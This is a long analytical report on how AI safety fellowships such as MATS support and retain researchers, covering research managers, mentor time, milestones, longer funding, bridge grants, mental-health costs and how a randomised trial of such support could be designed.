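Research managers may also hear about problems that mentors don't. Mentors help decide whether a fellow gets an extension, and funders may ask for their opinion, so fellows have a reason to hide difficulties from them. Regular meetings with a research manager make it easier to bring problems up, and because everyone has these meetings, nobody has to decide whether their problem is serious enough to ask for one. One fellow told MATS that the conversations had helped them avoid becoming more burned out, but an experienced researcher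 saw little need for the meetings.

In the winter 2023–24 survey, the median fellow estimated that research management had given them ten extra productive hours over ten weeks and was worth about as much as a $1,000 grant. Research management seems fairly cheap to provide. *Research Manager, AI Governance*, a 2026 advertisement for a similar post in London, offers the equivalent of £58,500 to £70,000 a year to support 8 to 14 fellows. At that pay, spending 90 minutes a week with a fellow for twelve weeks costs about £500 to £600, before overheads.

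### When mentors withdraw

Fellows found research managers more helpful during the 2024 extension than in the main programme. MATS attributes much of this to mentors' lower involvement and the greater independence it expected of fellows. In the main programme, a mentor who meets a fellow every week will probably notice that an experiment has stalled. Once those meetings become rare, the research manager may be the only person who regularly checks on the fellow's progress.

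Fellows particularly valued emotional support, accountability and help dealing with their mentors. Some felt more isolated than before. The advice MATS collected for future fellows included planning for a mentor's absence and not isolating oneself to be productive.

Some fellows, especially junior ones who had rarely worked with a manager, also complained that they didn't know what research managers could do for them. Others wanted managers to contact people more actively so that nobody would "fall through the cracks". In one case, new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research without knowing that person, and an introduction at the start could have saved them several weeks.

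Remote fellows, who made up almost half of the cohort, had a harder time. Fellows asked MATS for more chances to meet colleagues and join group discussions. The problem may have been larger than the feedback suggests, because most of the 16 people who answered the survey at the end of the extension had worked from the London office.

### Satisfaction is not an effect

None of these ratings shows that mentorship improves wellbeing or keeps people in the field. Someone can be grateful to a mentor and still leave when their funding runs out, and a good mentor will sometimes advise a person to leave. Most MATS alumni do stay in the field, but without a control group we can't know how many would have stayed anyway.

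Ratings may not even show whether one kind of support is better than another. In summer 2023, when coaching was still optional, MATS fellows rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and estimated that it had given them an average of 22 extra productive hours. The following winter, after the switch to research management, the averages were 7.9 and 21. The two services may have been equally good, or fellows may give similar ratings to any competent, friendly person who helps them.

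CeMENT's participants rated their workshop even more highly, at 6.63 out of 7. The rating showed that they enjoyed the workshop and found it useful, but measuring its effects took a lottery and years of follow-up.

In winter 2023–24, MATS asked fellows about their wellbeing, but only about how much it had improved because of a community manager, who dealt with conflicts and offered emotional support. The median fellow estimated a 5% improvement. Fellows had to guess how they would have felt without this help, which is difficult, and MATS did not compare them with people who had no such support.

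### Who should get a mentor's time?

MATS considers mentor time its main constraint. In winter 2023–24, 95% of its mentors said that taking another fellow would slow down their own research, and 20% said it would take time from their other fellows. The median fellow received two hours of mentor time a week, and a few very generous mentors raised the average to three. At that average, the roughly 120 people MATS offered places for summer 2026 would need 360 hours a week, the full working time of nine senior researchers.

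Some mentors may already be giving less time. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, written by another member of MATS's staff, describes the default as one 30-minute meeting a week, half the minimum in MATS's call for summer 2026. The two-hour median isn't directly comparable because it may include messages and comments on drafts as well as meetings.

When a programme grows faster than its supply of mentors, it can give each fellow less time, use less experienced mentors or reject more applicants. The alumni survey suggests that the first two make mentorship less valuable. Finding more good mentors would avoid this choice, and a September 2026 MATS job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*, lists headhunting them as one of the duties. But each new mentor gives up time they could have spent on research.

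Research managers can relieve some of the pressure. MATS asked mentors whether they would have spent the extra time themselves if there had been no research managers, and 57% said "probably not". Managers are easier to hire than senior alignment researchers, and they can take over planning, applications and many of the conversations about motivation. They can't fully replace a mentor's judgement about which problems are worth working on, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

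Independent researchers usually have neither. Some former extension fellows wanted mentoring, research management and career coaching to continue after the programme, but MATS was unsure whether this would be a good use of its resources.

CeMENT suggests that a small amount of a mentor's time can help a lot. The workshop had one or two mentors for every four or five women, which took between half a day and a day of mentors' time per participant, plus time to read the papers. A MATS fellow who gets three hours a week for ten weeks receives about four days. An independent researcher with no mentor might gain more from one of those days than the fellow would lose by giving it up, particularly if it came before the researcher chose a project. Nobody has tested this, and one day of advice would do little to relieve loneliness over the following six months.

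## Do milestones and longer funding help?

Good advice at the start can help a researcher choose a better project, but it can't show whether the project will still be worth doing three months later. Many programmes therefore set milestones, which are agreed dates for having something ready, such as a plan, a first result or a draft. Researchers on short grants have to show results before the work has had time to produce any, a separate problem that longer funding addresses.

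### What milestones can do

A milestone can make a large task easier to start, since "run the first experiment by 1 March" is more manageable than "understand deception in language models". It also gives other people something to comment on, and they may notice that a project is failing while there is still time to change it.

The value of an early review depends on how often projects fail and how good the reviewers are. In an invented example, a researcher on a six-month grant has a 30% chance of having chosen a project with a fatal flaw, which they would notice on their own in week 20. A reviewer in week 6 would catch half of these flaws. The review would save about two weeks on average (15% of 14 weeks), and preparing for it might take two days. Five monthly reviews would take two working weeks to prepare for, and the later ones would save much less because fewer flaws and fewer weeks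 would be left.

Reporting on milestones takes time, but milestones probably do more harm by leading researchers to choose projects that fit the deadlines. Someone who has to show a result in March has a good reason to run another variation on a known test and avoid an idea that will probably fail but would matter more if it worked. Programmes can easily miss this problem because researchers don't report on the projects they decided not to try.

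### Paying departments to change the doctorate

By the late 1980s, American doctoral students in the humanities took a median of about nine years to finish. Even in some of the most highly regarded programmes, more than half of the students commonly left without a degree. Earlier funding for individual students or graduate schools had not solved the problem, so in 1991 the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation began the Graduate Education Initiative, which paid departments to reorganise their programmes. *Educating Scholars* (Ehrenberg, Zuckerman and colleagues, 2009) reports the results.

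According to their earlier summary, *The Graduate Education Initiative* (2006), the foundation gave 54 departments at ten leading universities about $58 million over ten years, or roughly $113,000 per department per year. Each department wrote its own plan, and the summary describes five. Four introduced earlier reviews of students' progress, four required regular meetings with advisers, and three required academics to report regularly on dissertation progress. Two gave a final year of funding only to students who had finished two chapters. Some departments also started workshops, partly to make students less isolated.

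The foundation first planned only to compare students who started before and after the changes, but it later added a control group of 47 departments that received no money. The universities chose which departments took part, so the control group was not a random sample.

Groen, Jakubson and colleagues (2006) used this comparison in *Program Design and Student Outcomes in Graduate Education* and found modest improvements. In an early version of their analysis, they estimated that the initiative reduced the share of students leaving their programmes by 2 to 4 percentage points and shortened the average time to a degree by 0.12 to 0.14 years, or six to seven weeks. If each department admitted about 14 students a year, as numbers in a later survey suggest, the foundation spent roughly $200,000 to $400,000 per additional graduate. The money also helped students who would have finished anyway,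 but this was an expensive way to reduce attrition.

Groen and colleagues concluded that part of the improvement came from better financial support and from admitting smaller cohorts of students with higher test scores. A fellowship could likewise lower its attrition by becoming more selective, without helping anyone it admitted. However, some comparison departments may have copied the reforms, in which case the true effect was larger than the estimate.

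### Which changes mattered?

In *Inside the Black Box of Doctoral Education*, Ehrenberg, Jakubson and colleagues (2006) used a survey of 13,552 people who had started a doctorate in the participating and comparison departments. They combined the answers into seven scales, on which one unit is roughly a standard deviation. They then estimated how much the initiative had changed scores on each scale and how each scale was related to attrition.

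| Feature of the programme | Change due to the initiative (units) | Difference in attrition by year 7 for each extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| Required seminars | +0.45 | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Work expected over the summer | +0.41 | +0.6 points (not significant) |
| Clear rules and monitoring of progress | +0.32 | −1.3 points |
| Quality of advising | +0.23 (not significant) | −5.1 points |
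| Financial support | +0.11 (not significant) | −2.3 points |
| Departmental culture | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.6 points (not significant) |
| Exams adapted to students' research | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.1 points (not significant) |

The departments changed seminars and summer work the most, and neither seems to have kept students from leaving. A department can easily announce extra requirements, but better advising depends on many individual academics changing what they do. Some departments also drew up long lists of reforms and then found them hard to enforce.

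Ehrenberg and colleagues credit the initiative's success mainly to clearer expectations and to departments encouraging students to finish quickly. They estimate that clearer expectations reduced attrition by about 0.4 percentage points and encouragement by about 0.5, so together they would account for between a quarter and a half of the total effect. But the evidence that encouragement contributed is weak, because the initiative no longer had a clear effect on encouragement when the analysis gave more weight to cohorts with more survey responses.

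Advising had by far the strongest link with staying, but part of that link could exist because people who leave a doctorate remember their advisers less kindly. The scale for clear rules has the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree, because most of its questions ask about facts, such as whether students received deadlines in writing.

Departments' expectations also seemed to matter. Attrition was higher where students said their department wanted them to polish their dissertations or publish articles even if this delayed the degree. But students who published during the doctorate were more likely to get a tenure-track job afterwards. Alignment fellows face a similar choice. Writing up a modest result quickly gives them something finished, but a stronger paper might do more to get them hired.

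All of these departments already had courses, examinations and advisers, so the study compares more structured programmes with less structured ones. An independent researcher is closer to someone doing an individual doctorate, common in Germany, with one supervisor and few or no set courses. Comparing completion rates between individual and structured doctorates could easily mislead, because structured programmes often select students more competitively and fund them more reliably. The American results suggest that adding structure to an existing programme helps a little. The benefit could be larger for someone who starts with none, but that is a guess.

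### Do deadlines work without feedback?

A milestone combines a deadline with a chance to get comments, and experiments can test the effect of the deadline alone. The best-known experiments are in *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). In one, participants had three weeks to find the errors in three texts. Some had a deadline every week, some had a single deadline at the end, and some chose their own deadlines.

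Ariely and Wertenbroch found that people were willing to set themselves deadlines with fines for missing them, which suggests they knew they might procrastinate. Self-chosen deadlines helped, but less than evenly spaced ones set by the experimenters. For years this was an attractive argument for giving researchers fixed dates instead of letting them choose.

*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) did not reproduce that result. It repeated the study with adults enrolled at a large American public university and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Evenly spaced deadlines did not do notably better than the others.

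Another field experiment also found little evidence that deadlines help. Bisin and Hyndman (2014), in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, gave students tasks that took effort and had a fixed due date. Many students wanted to set themselves earlier deadlines, but these did not appear to make them more likely to finish. People may therefore ask for deadlines and appreciate them without getting more done.

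Proofreading is a poor model of research, where people often don't know what to do next and may discover halfway through that they chose the wrong question. Deadlines might help more when the task is vague and lasts for months. Still, these experiments make it less likely that deadlines alone do much good. If milestones help researchers, it is probably mainly because someone competent reviews the work and says what is wrong with it.

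### Milestones in alignment fellowships

The MATS extension from April to July 2024 had almost no formal structure, but fellows still worked towards outside deadlines. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were due on 22 May, and those to an interpretability workshop were due a week later. MATS says such deadlines tend to shape how fellows approach their projects.

About 75% of the fellows published their results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a collection of code. MATS also gives a figure of 57% for conference or peer-reviewed papers, but in one place this is 57% of the fellows who had published something, or about 43% of all fellows, and in another it is 57% of the whole cohort. MATS does not say how many people these percentages cover, but among the 18 who took part in the follow-up, the two versions would differ by only two or three people.

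Either figure is good for a four-month programme. But MATS had accepted these fellows partly for their research plans and their mentors' endorsements, so many might have published anyway. Fellows were evenly split between falling short of, meeting and exceeding their own output goals. Publication counts also don't measure whether the projects were the right ones.

Some fellows wanted a little more structure, and MATS proposed "soft" milestones tied to conference deadlines, along with regular sessions for the whole cohort to share progress. Research managers would help fellows plan towards these dates, because fellows tended to concentrate on the next hands-on task. MATS does not have to invent or enforce conference deadlines, and meeting one produces something that employers recognise.

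Deadlines are less useful for catching mistakes. A fellow who started on 1 April and submitted to NeurIPS had about seven weeks, which favours projects that were already going well. The conference announced its decisions in September, two months after the extension had ended and too late to rescue a failing project. Showing a colleague a rough draft in late April would have been more useful. The progress sessions might therefore matter more than the deadlines, though MATS hasn't published a comparison of either with the looser format.

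The main programme has more formal milestones. One of the 72 respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey complained that writing a research proposal and preparing a five-minute talk "took quite a bit of time away from research". The complaint is reasonable. If the two assignments took a week, they would take up a tenth of a ten-week programme, compared with about 1% of a two-year grant.

The proposal can also save fellows time later. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, many reused parts of their research plans when they applied for grants to fund the extension. An assignment like this adds much less work if fellows would soon have had to write something similar anyway.

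### Longer funding for eminent scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) is the best-known evidence for funding researchers patiently. It compares biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists on NIH grants. HHMI is a private funder that gives its investigators a lot of freedom, tolerates early failure and judges them on long-term success. According to MIT News, NIH grants last three to five years, have more specific aims and stop immediately if the NIH doesn't renew them.

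The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes and another 92 who held a special NIH award for highly promising projects. Ordinary NIH grantees would have been an unfair comparison, because HHMI chooses people who are already doing well.

Azoulay and colleagues then used propensity-score weighting to make the groups more alike. This method estimates each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their earlier record, and gives more weight to NIH scientists with a higher chance. Suppose 60% of the HHMI group but only 30% of the NIH group already had a very highly cited paper. Giving each NIH scientist with such a paper a weight of 2, and each of the others a weight of about 0.57, would bring the NIH group to 60% as well. They combined this weighting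 with difference-in-differences, as the Swedish studies of doctoral students did.

HHMI scientists went on to publish high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the NIH group. They also moved into new topics more often, judging by the keywords on their articles. This is what one would expect if people take more risks when an early failure won't end their funding.

The weighting can only adjust for what the researchers could measure. HHMI's selectors may have known about promising unpublished results, or been good at spotting people about to do their best work, and either would make the funding look more effective than it was. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, argues that the reported effect may be too large to be true. An HHMI appointment also brings prestige, which can attract better students and collaborators.

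Even if the whole effect is real, it is hard to attribute to the length of the funding. HHMI appointments at the time ran for five years, with renewal common, which is not much more than the longer NIH grants. The programs differed more in how much freedom scientists had and what happened if a project failed. Even the "short" grants in this study were also much longer than the six-month grants an alignment researcher might have.

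Unlike a newcomer, an HHMI investigator has already shown good judgement about which problems to pursue, and usually has a laboratory, a university post and a reputation that can survive a failed project. A newcomer might spend two years on a mistaken idea without realising it, then have little to show the next employer. Nintil points out that HHMI serves a narrow elite, and that Azoulay himself is unsure how far the model can scale. The study measured influential papers, so it doesn't show whether patient funding would make researchers happier or keep them in the field.

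### What more time might do for newcomers

The general point about incentives probably does carry over, because short grants force people to show results very early. Suppose a researcher on a six-month grant wants a decision on the next one a month before the money ends, and the funder takes six weeks to decide. They have to apply after about 16 weeks, so a project that needs five months to produce its first result is a bad choice, however good the idea. With a two-year grant, they would have about 94 weeks before they had to apply.

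Almost all the MATS fellows on the 2024 extension had applied because they wanted to continue their research, and they generally felt they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week programme. Many said the extension was often the only stage at which they produced work that outsiders could judge. One fellow, Sara Price, thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time to explore and collaborate, but others missed the energy of the main programme.

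It is less clear whether longer funding keeps newcomers in research. In the survey of American doctoral students, the financial support scale depended almost entirely on whether departments promised entering students at least two years of funding. First-year attrition was 2.9 percentage points lower for each additional unit on this scale. By the eleventh year, the difference had shrunk to 1.1 points and could have been due to chance.

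The initiative's designers had wanted funding to depend on progress, but departments competing for students promised several years of support upfront. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that these offers reduced departures after the first year but seemed to increase them later, so some students may have left after four or five years instead of one.

A two-year grant could have the same effect in alignment. Some of the researchers it kept longer would do good work they could not have finished in six months. Others would leave anyway when it ended, and someone with serious doubts after six months could find it harder to leave with eighteen months of funding left.

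## What should field-building programmes do, and how could they test it?

Field-building programmes try to increase the number or quality of people working on AI safety. They can count recruits within months, but it takes years to find out whether those recruits have lasting careers.

Kairos, which runs SPAR and supports university groups, recently looked for past participants who now work full-time at core AI safety organisations and found about 80. That is encouraging for an organisation founded in mid-2024. But Kairos did not say what share of participants this was, and anyone who got such a job and then left would not be counted. Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship and that over 65% have published work from it, but does not report what they did next.

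Surveys by funders have a similar gap. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes a 2023 Coefficient Giving survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation that the funder supported as one of the four main influences on their careers. This is good evidence that programmes can change what people work on, but it can't show how many others the same programmes attracted and then lost, because the survey wasn't designed to find them.

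### Is retention the right problem?

Many people who run or fund these programmes think other shortages matter more. BlueDot's page for a planned grant scheme, *The Bridge*, says the field's biggest bottleneck is getting the right people to "go all-in". Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025.

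But Kairos and Constellation think that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10%, and that the field has a greater shortage of generalists who can run programmes and organisations. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior supervisors was limiting hiring even where there was money for it. One contributor to *TilmanR's Shortform* objected to expanding training programmes because, if there are too few paid positions, most participants will not find one when they finish.

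These claims are compatible, because a field can have too few experienced people and too many beginners at once. They also make retention more important, since today's juniors are the most obvious source of senior researchers. If 10% of a group leave each year, 59 of every 100 remain after five years, compared with 77 if 5% leave. To have 77 remaining with 10% leaving each year, a programme would have to recruit about 131 people instead of 100. However, keeping people helps the field only if there is useful work for them.

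The best argument for putting entry first is that newcomers now contribute sooner. Kairos used to estimate that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. So someone who does two years of good work and then leaves may have been well worth recruiting. Ten-year careers also matter less if transformative AI arrives within a few years. But many people fall outside this promising group, and someone who gave up a stable job still faces the consequences if the move fails.

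### What could programmes offer?

Programmes can help researchers cope with difficult conditions or improve the conditions themselves. The table compares seven options. The ratings are judgements, and most of the evidence comes from other groups of researchers.

| Option | What it changes | Likely benefit | Rough cost per person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge grant between posts | Conditions | Fewer people leave because of a gap in pay | $15,000 for three months | Moderate, from biomedical laboratories |
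| Earlier renewal decisions | Conditions | Less worry and more time to find other work | Mostly staff time | Moderate but indirect |
| Shared office | Conditions | Less isolation | A desk fee | Weak |
| Therapy or peer group | The person | Fewer symptoms, with an unknown effect on staying | Free to moderate | Fairly good for therapy and symptoms, none for staying |
| Research manager after the programme | Both | Someone notices a stalled project or a struggling researcher | About £400 for six months | Weak, mainly participants' ratings |
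| Career plan with a fallback | The person | Less time unemployed | A few hours of coaching | None |
| Help to leave well | Both | A better next job and less shame | Perhaps a month's pay | None |

Bridge grants probably deserve the first serious test, because late funding drove junior scientists out of American research even when the money eventually came. The grants would also help people who narrowly miss an extension. In one recent cohort, 30% of the fellows who applied for an extension did not receive funding (Pivotal, 2025).

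BlueDot could probably offer a three-month bridge without much new administration. It decides on its *Career Transition Grants* in about two weeks and has awarded 84 of them, totalling $5.3 million, or about $63,000 on average. These grants fund moves into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity and generally start at $20,000, but BlueDot already makes smaller grants that can cover living costs. A bridge could prolong a hopeless job search, so a funder should probably offer it only once to each person.

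Deciding renewals earlier gives researchers less time to produce work for the funder to judge. If a funder decides three months before a six-month grant ends, the researcher has only three months of work to show. Notice pay avoids this problem because the funder decides at the usual time but pays two more months to anyone it turns down. If grants pay $5,000 a month and the funder refuses 40% of renewals, this would add $4,000 to the average cost of a grant.

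Staff shortages may also delay decisions. A Coefficient Giving staff member said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that some organisations were waiting for a renewal decision because nobody had time to investigate. The funder has since simplified its approvals so that a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Funders can also give more warning when they pause a scheme. The Future of Life Institute is taking no fellowship applications in autumn 2026 and has no timeline for reopening, but it has told applicants to plan accordingly.

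Among fellows who signed up for the London office during the 2024 MATS extension, 58% worked there regularly, 25% less often and 17% hardly ever. Remote fellows often had visa or personal reasons for staying away, so a travel budget for a week with collaborators might help them more than a desk in London.

Therapy is worth offering even if it keeps nobody in the field, because depressed people should be able to get help. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* suggests therapy sessions within fellowships, support inside organisations and free services for everyone else, and gives a rough guess of $300,000 for all three. Therapy is a poor substitute for fixing problems with the job, though. It might help a researcher who can't sleep because their grant ends in five weeks, but a decision on further funding would help more.

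There is hardly any evidence for the cheapest options. To reduce unemployment after its extension, MATS proposed regular career coaching, backup plans and early identification of people at risk, such as those with visa problems or only one plan. A fallback works best with a date attached, for example "if I have no offer by 1 March, I will apply for software jobs". That decision is much easier to make while there is still money in the bank.

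### Does poor mental health cost the field 6 to 7% of its output?

If mental health problems reduce research output enough, spending on mental health would be justified even for funders who care only about research. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, asked the AI model Fable 5 how much productivity the AI safety workforce loses to these problems. Its estimate was 6 to 7% of total output, with an 80% interval of roughly 3 to 13%. Hazell had only skimmed the model's report but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the true loss was larger.

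Any such estimate depends on how many people are affected and how much work each loses. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 52% of respondents said their difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. If everyone else lost nothing, a total loss of 6.5% would mean each of these people lost 12.5% of their output, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. A loss of that size is plausible, but the survey did not measure it.

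Response bias could make the loss look larger than it is. If people whose effectiveness suffered were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 35%, and the estimated loss would fall to 4.4%. Hazell also assumed, without checking, that people in AI safety resembled the survey's mixed sample or were perhaps worse off.

Some of the loss may come from failing projects, which treatment wouldn't fix. But the estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out people who have already quit.

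For a funder, the recoverable loss matters more than the total. The estimated total loss of 6.5% is about 70 people's work, based on the 2025 count of 1,100 full-time equivalents. If a year of one person's work is worth $150,000, a $300,000 support scheme would pay for itself by recovering two people's work, or about 0.2% of the field's output. That is a small part of the estimated loss, and it would still be small if the total were 3%. The estimate is a decent reason to pay for a pilot and a careful evaluation. It doesn't help a funder choose between therapy, notice pay and offices, because it doesn't show how much of the loss any of them would recover.

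### How large would a trial need to be?

Suppose several programmes want to know whether guaranteed bridge funding reduces attrition from the field over two years. They expect 20% to leave without the guarantee, which is close to the losses that fellowships report, and hope to reduce this to 10%. With equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

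Here p₁ is the attrition rate without the guarantee and p₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if the guarantee halves attrition. With rates of 0.20 and 0.10, the trial needs 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01 = 196 people per group, or 392 in total.

Halving attrition would be a remarkable success, and detecting a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 people per group. If only 70% of the people offered a bridge would benefit from it, a ten-point effect shrinks to seven points across the whole group, and the trial needs about 440 people per group instead of 196. A small trial that found no significant difference would therefore be very weak evidence that the bridge doesn't work.

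A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. If half of them had no job or further funding arranged and agreed to take part, MATS would need seven cohorts to reach 392 people. MATS has advertised for staff to handle three or more intakes a year, so recruitment alone would take over two years. Pooling participants from several programmes would be faster. There are 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, so the trial would need fewer than one in five of a year's fellows. The programmes would have to agree on eligibility, the offer and what counts as leaving before the trial started.

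### A lottery, or a staggered start

A lottery is fairest when more people qualify than a programme can afford to help. After checking eligibility, staff draw lots separately within each programme and career stage, so that one group doesn't end up with all the experienced researchers. As with CeMENT, they should tell everyone the choice was random, and the analysis should compare the groups as drawn, whether or not people used the money. People who lose can still apply for other funding, and anyone in acute distress should get help without entering a lottery.

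Programmes could test a second kind of support on the same participants by holding a separate lottery for six months of meetings with a research manager. A quarter of participants would get both kinds of support, a quarter would get neither, and the rest would get one. This works well if neither kind of support changes the effect of the other much.

A bridge guarantee costs less than it might seem because many people won't use it. If 40% of the 196 people offered one used it for an average of two months, at $5,000 a month, it would cost about $784,000. For comparison, Kairos has just raised $50 million for two years of work.

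A programme that wants to help everyone can stagger the start instead. Half the participants, chosen at random, get a research manager in January, and the others get one in July. The July group serves as the control group for six months, which is long enough to measure loneliness or stress but too short to learn much about careers. Offices and peer groups are harder to test because people who get them can share the benefits with those who don't. If someone with a funded desk takes a friend from the control group to lunch every day, the trial will underestimate the effect.

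### What to record, and who should see it

Participants should answer the same questions before the lottery and after 6, 12 and 24 months. At six months, the most useful outcomes are days without pay, months of funding left, loneliness, and scores on the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. At 12 months, programmes should also record whether participants are still doing research and whether they have a permanent contract, a temporary one or another grant. The main outcome would be whether participants still work in the field at 24 months, with "work in the field" defined in advance.

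Some participants will stop responding. Kairos found its 80 alumni by having an AI agent look them up and then checking each result by hand, and a trial's organisers could do the same for people who don't reply. The person checking should not know who won the lottery. A web search can't measure depression, however, so the organisers would still have to work hard to keep people responding.

People have good reason to be careful about what they tell a funder. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* held back criticism of an organisation because it might later act as a reference and knew other potential employers. Admitting to depression would feel even riskier, so grantees who must soon reapply for funding may say they are doing better than they are.

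An outside research group, such as a university team, should therefore collect the wellbeing answers and store them separately from names. Funders and mentors should see only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. In a cohort of 18, "one unemployed remote fellow" may identify someone. The PHQ-9 also asks about suicidal thoughts, so the team needs a clinician who will read those answers promptly. If it can't provide one, it should use the PHQ-8.

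Career outcomes are less sensitive than wellbeing data and easier to share. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that could also track their later careers. Kairos asks for consent, and candidates can see their profiles and opt out. Since employers will use the database to find recruits, it should not include wellbeing data.

### The missing census

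A trial would be easier to plan if anyone knew how many people leave in an ordinary year. 80,000 Hours' *Fill out this census* is a hiring database, so it is a poor source for this figure. It invites anyone interested in reducing AI risk, including people who don't yet work in the field, and shares their details with over 100 potential employers or cofounders. This is useful for finding a job, but it makes the census a bad place to admit that you are burned out or thinking of leaving.

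Counting staff by organisation can also overstate how many people work on AI safety. A commenter on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), who worked at a centre counted as 25 full-time equivalents, pointed out that much of its work was on broader questions of ethics and governance.

A proper census could start with existing lists of funders' grantees, programmes' fellows and employers' staff. After removing duplicates, researchers could draw a random sample of a few hundred people and try hard to reach each one. A sample of 400 from a workforce of 3,000 would give percentages accurate to within about five points, provided nearly everyone replied. Surveying the same people each year would show how many leave, and whether independent researchers leave more often than employees. EA Funds already plans quarterly reports on its new fund's grants, and could add a yearly count of what former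 individual grantees are doing.

### What programmes owe the people they recruit

Kairos has noticed more people making what it calls "highly risky lateral moves" into AI safety, such as dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs. It thinks the urgency behind these moves is one reason its most promising participants now contribute sooner. The risk falls mostly on the people who move. At least three people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families.

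Adults can decide to take such a risk, but a programme that encourages it should help them understand the odds. It could publish how many of last year's participants had paid work in the field a year later, how many did not, and how many it couldn't trace. The people MATS interviewed expect less demand for junior technical work within two to five years, and applicants should know that before they quit their jobs. Students can often take a leave of absence instead of dropping out.

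Appeals for talent can also mislead people. When Coefficient Giving called for more grantmakers, the writer Scott Alexander replied by describing organisations that say they desperately need people, then reject thousands of capable applicants. He no longer urges friends to apply for such jobs. Coefficient Giving answered that some of its grantmaking roles suit new graduates, but another commenter pointed out that the people it gave as examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

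A commenter on Bergal's essay had met dozens of people who seemed under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone replied, agreeing that some people shouldn't switch, but arguing that talented people often hold back because they feel like imposters, and that many should move because "We're in an emergency". Both could be right about different people. Recruiters can't always tell who is unsuited to the work and who only lacks confidence, which is a good reason to make it easy for people to try it and return to their previous work.

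Another commenter proposed insurance that would pay people who start field-building projects $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project fails and they can't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 per person, but most people would probably find work much sooner. If 20 of 100 insured people claimed $3,500 a month for four months, payouts would total $280,000, or $2,800 per insured person. Similar insurance with a shorter payout period could cover researchers who leave a job at a programme's urging.

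Programmes that measure retention will be tempted to maximise it, and they could do so by making people feel guilty about leaving or by offering another short grant to someone who should have stopped a year ago. A trial should therefore follow leavers as carefully as stayers and ask both groups how satisfied they are with their work. If bridge grants kept ten more people in the field who were miserable and did little useful research, the attrition rate would improve but everyone involved would be worse off.
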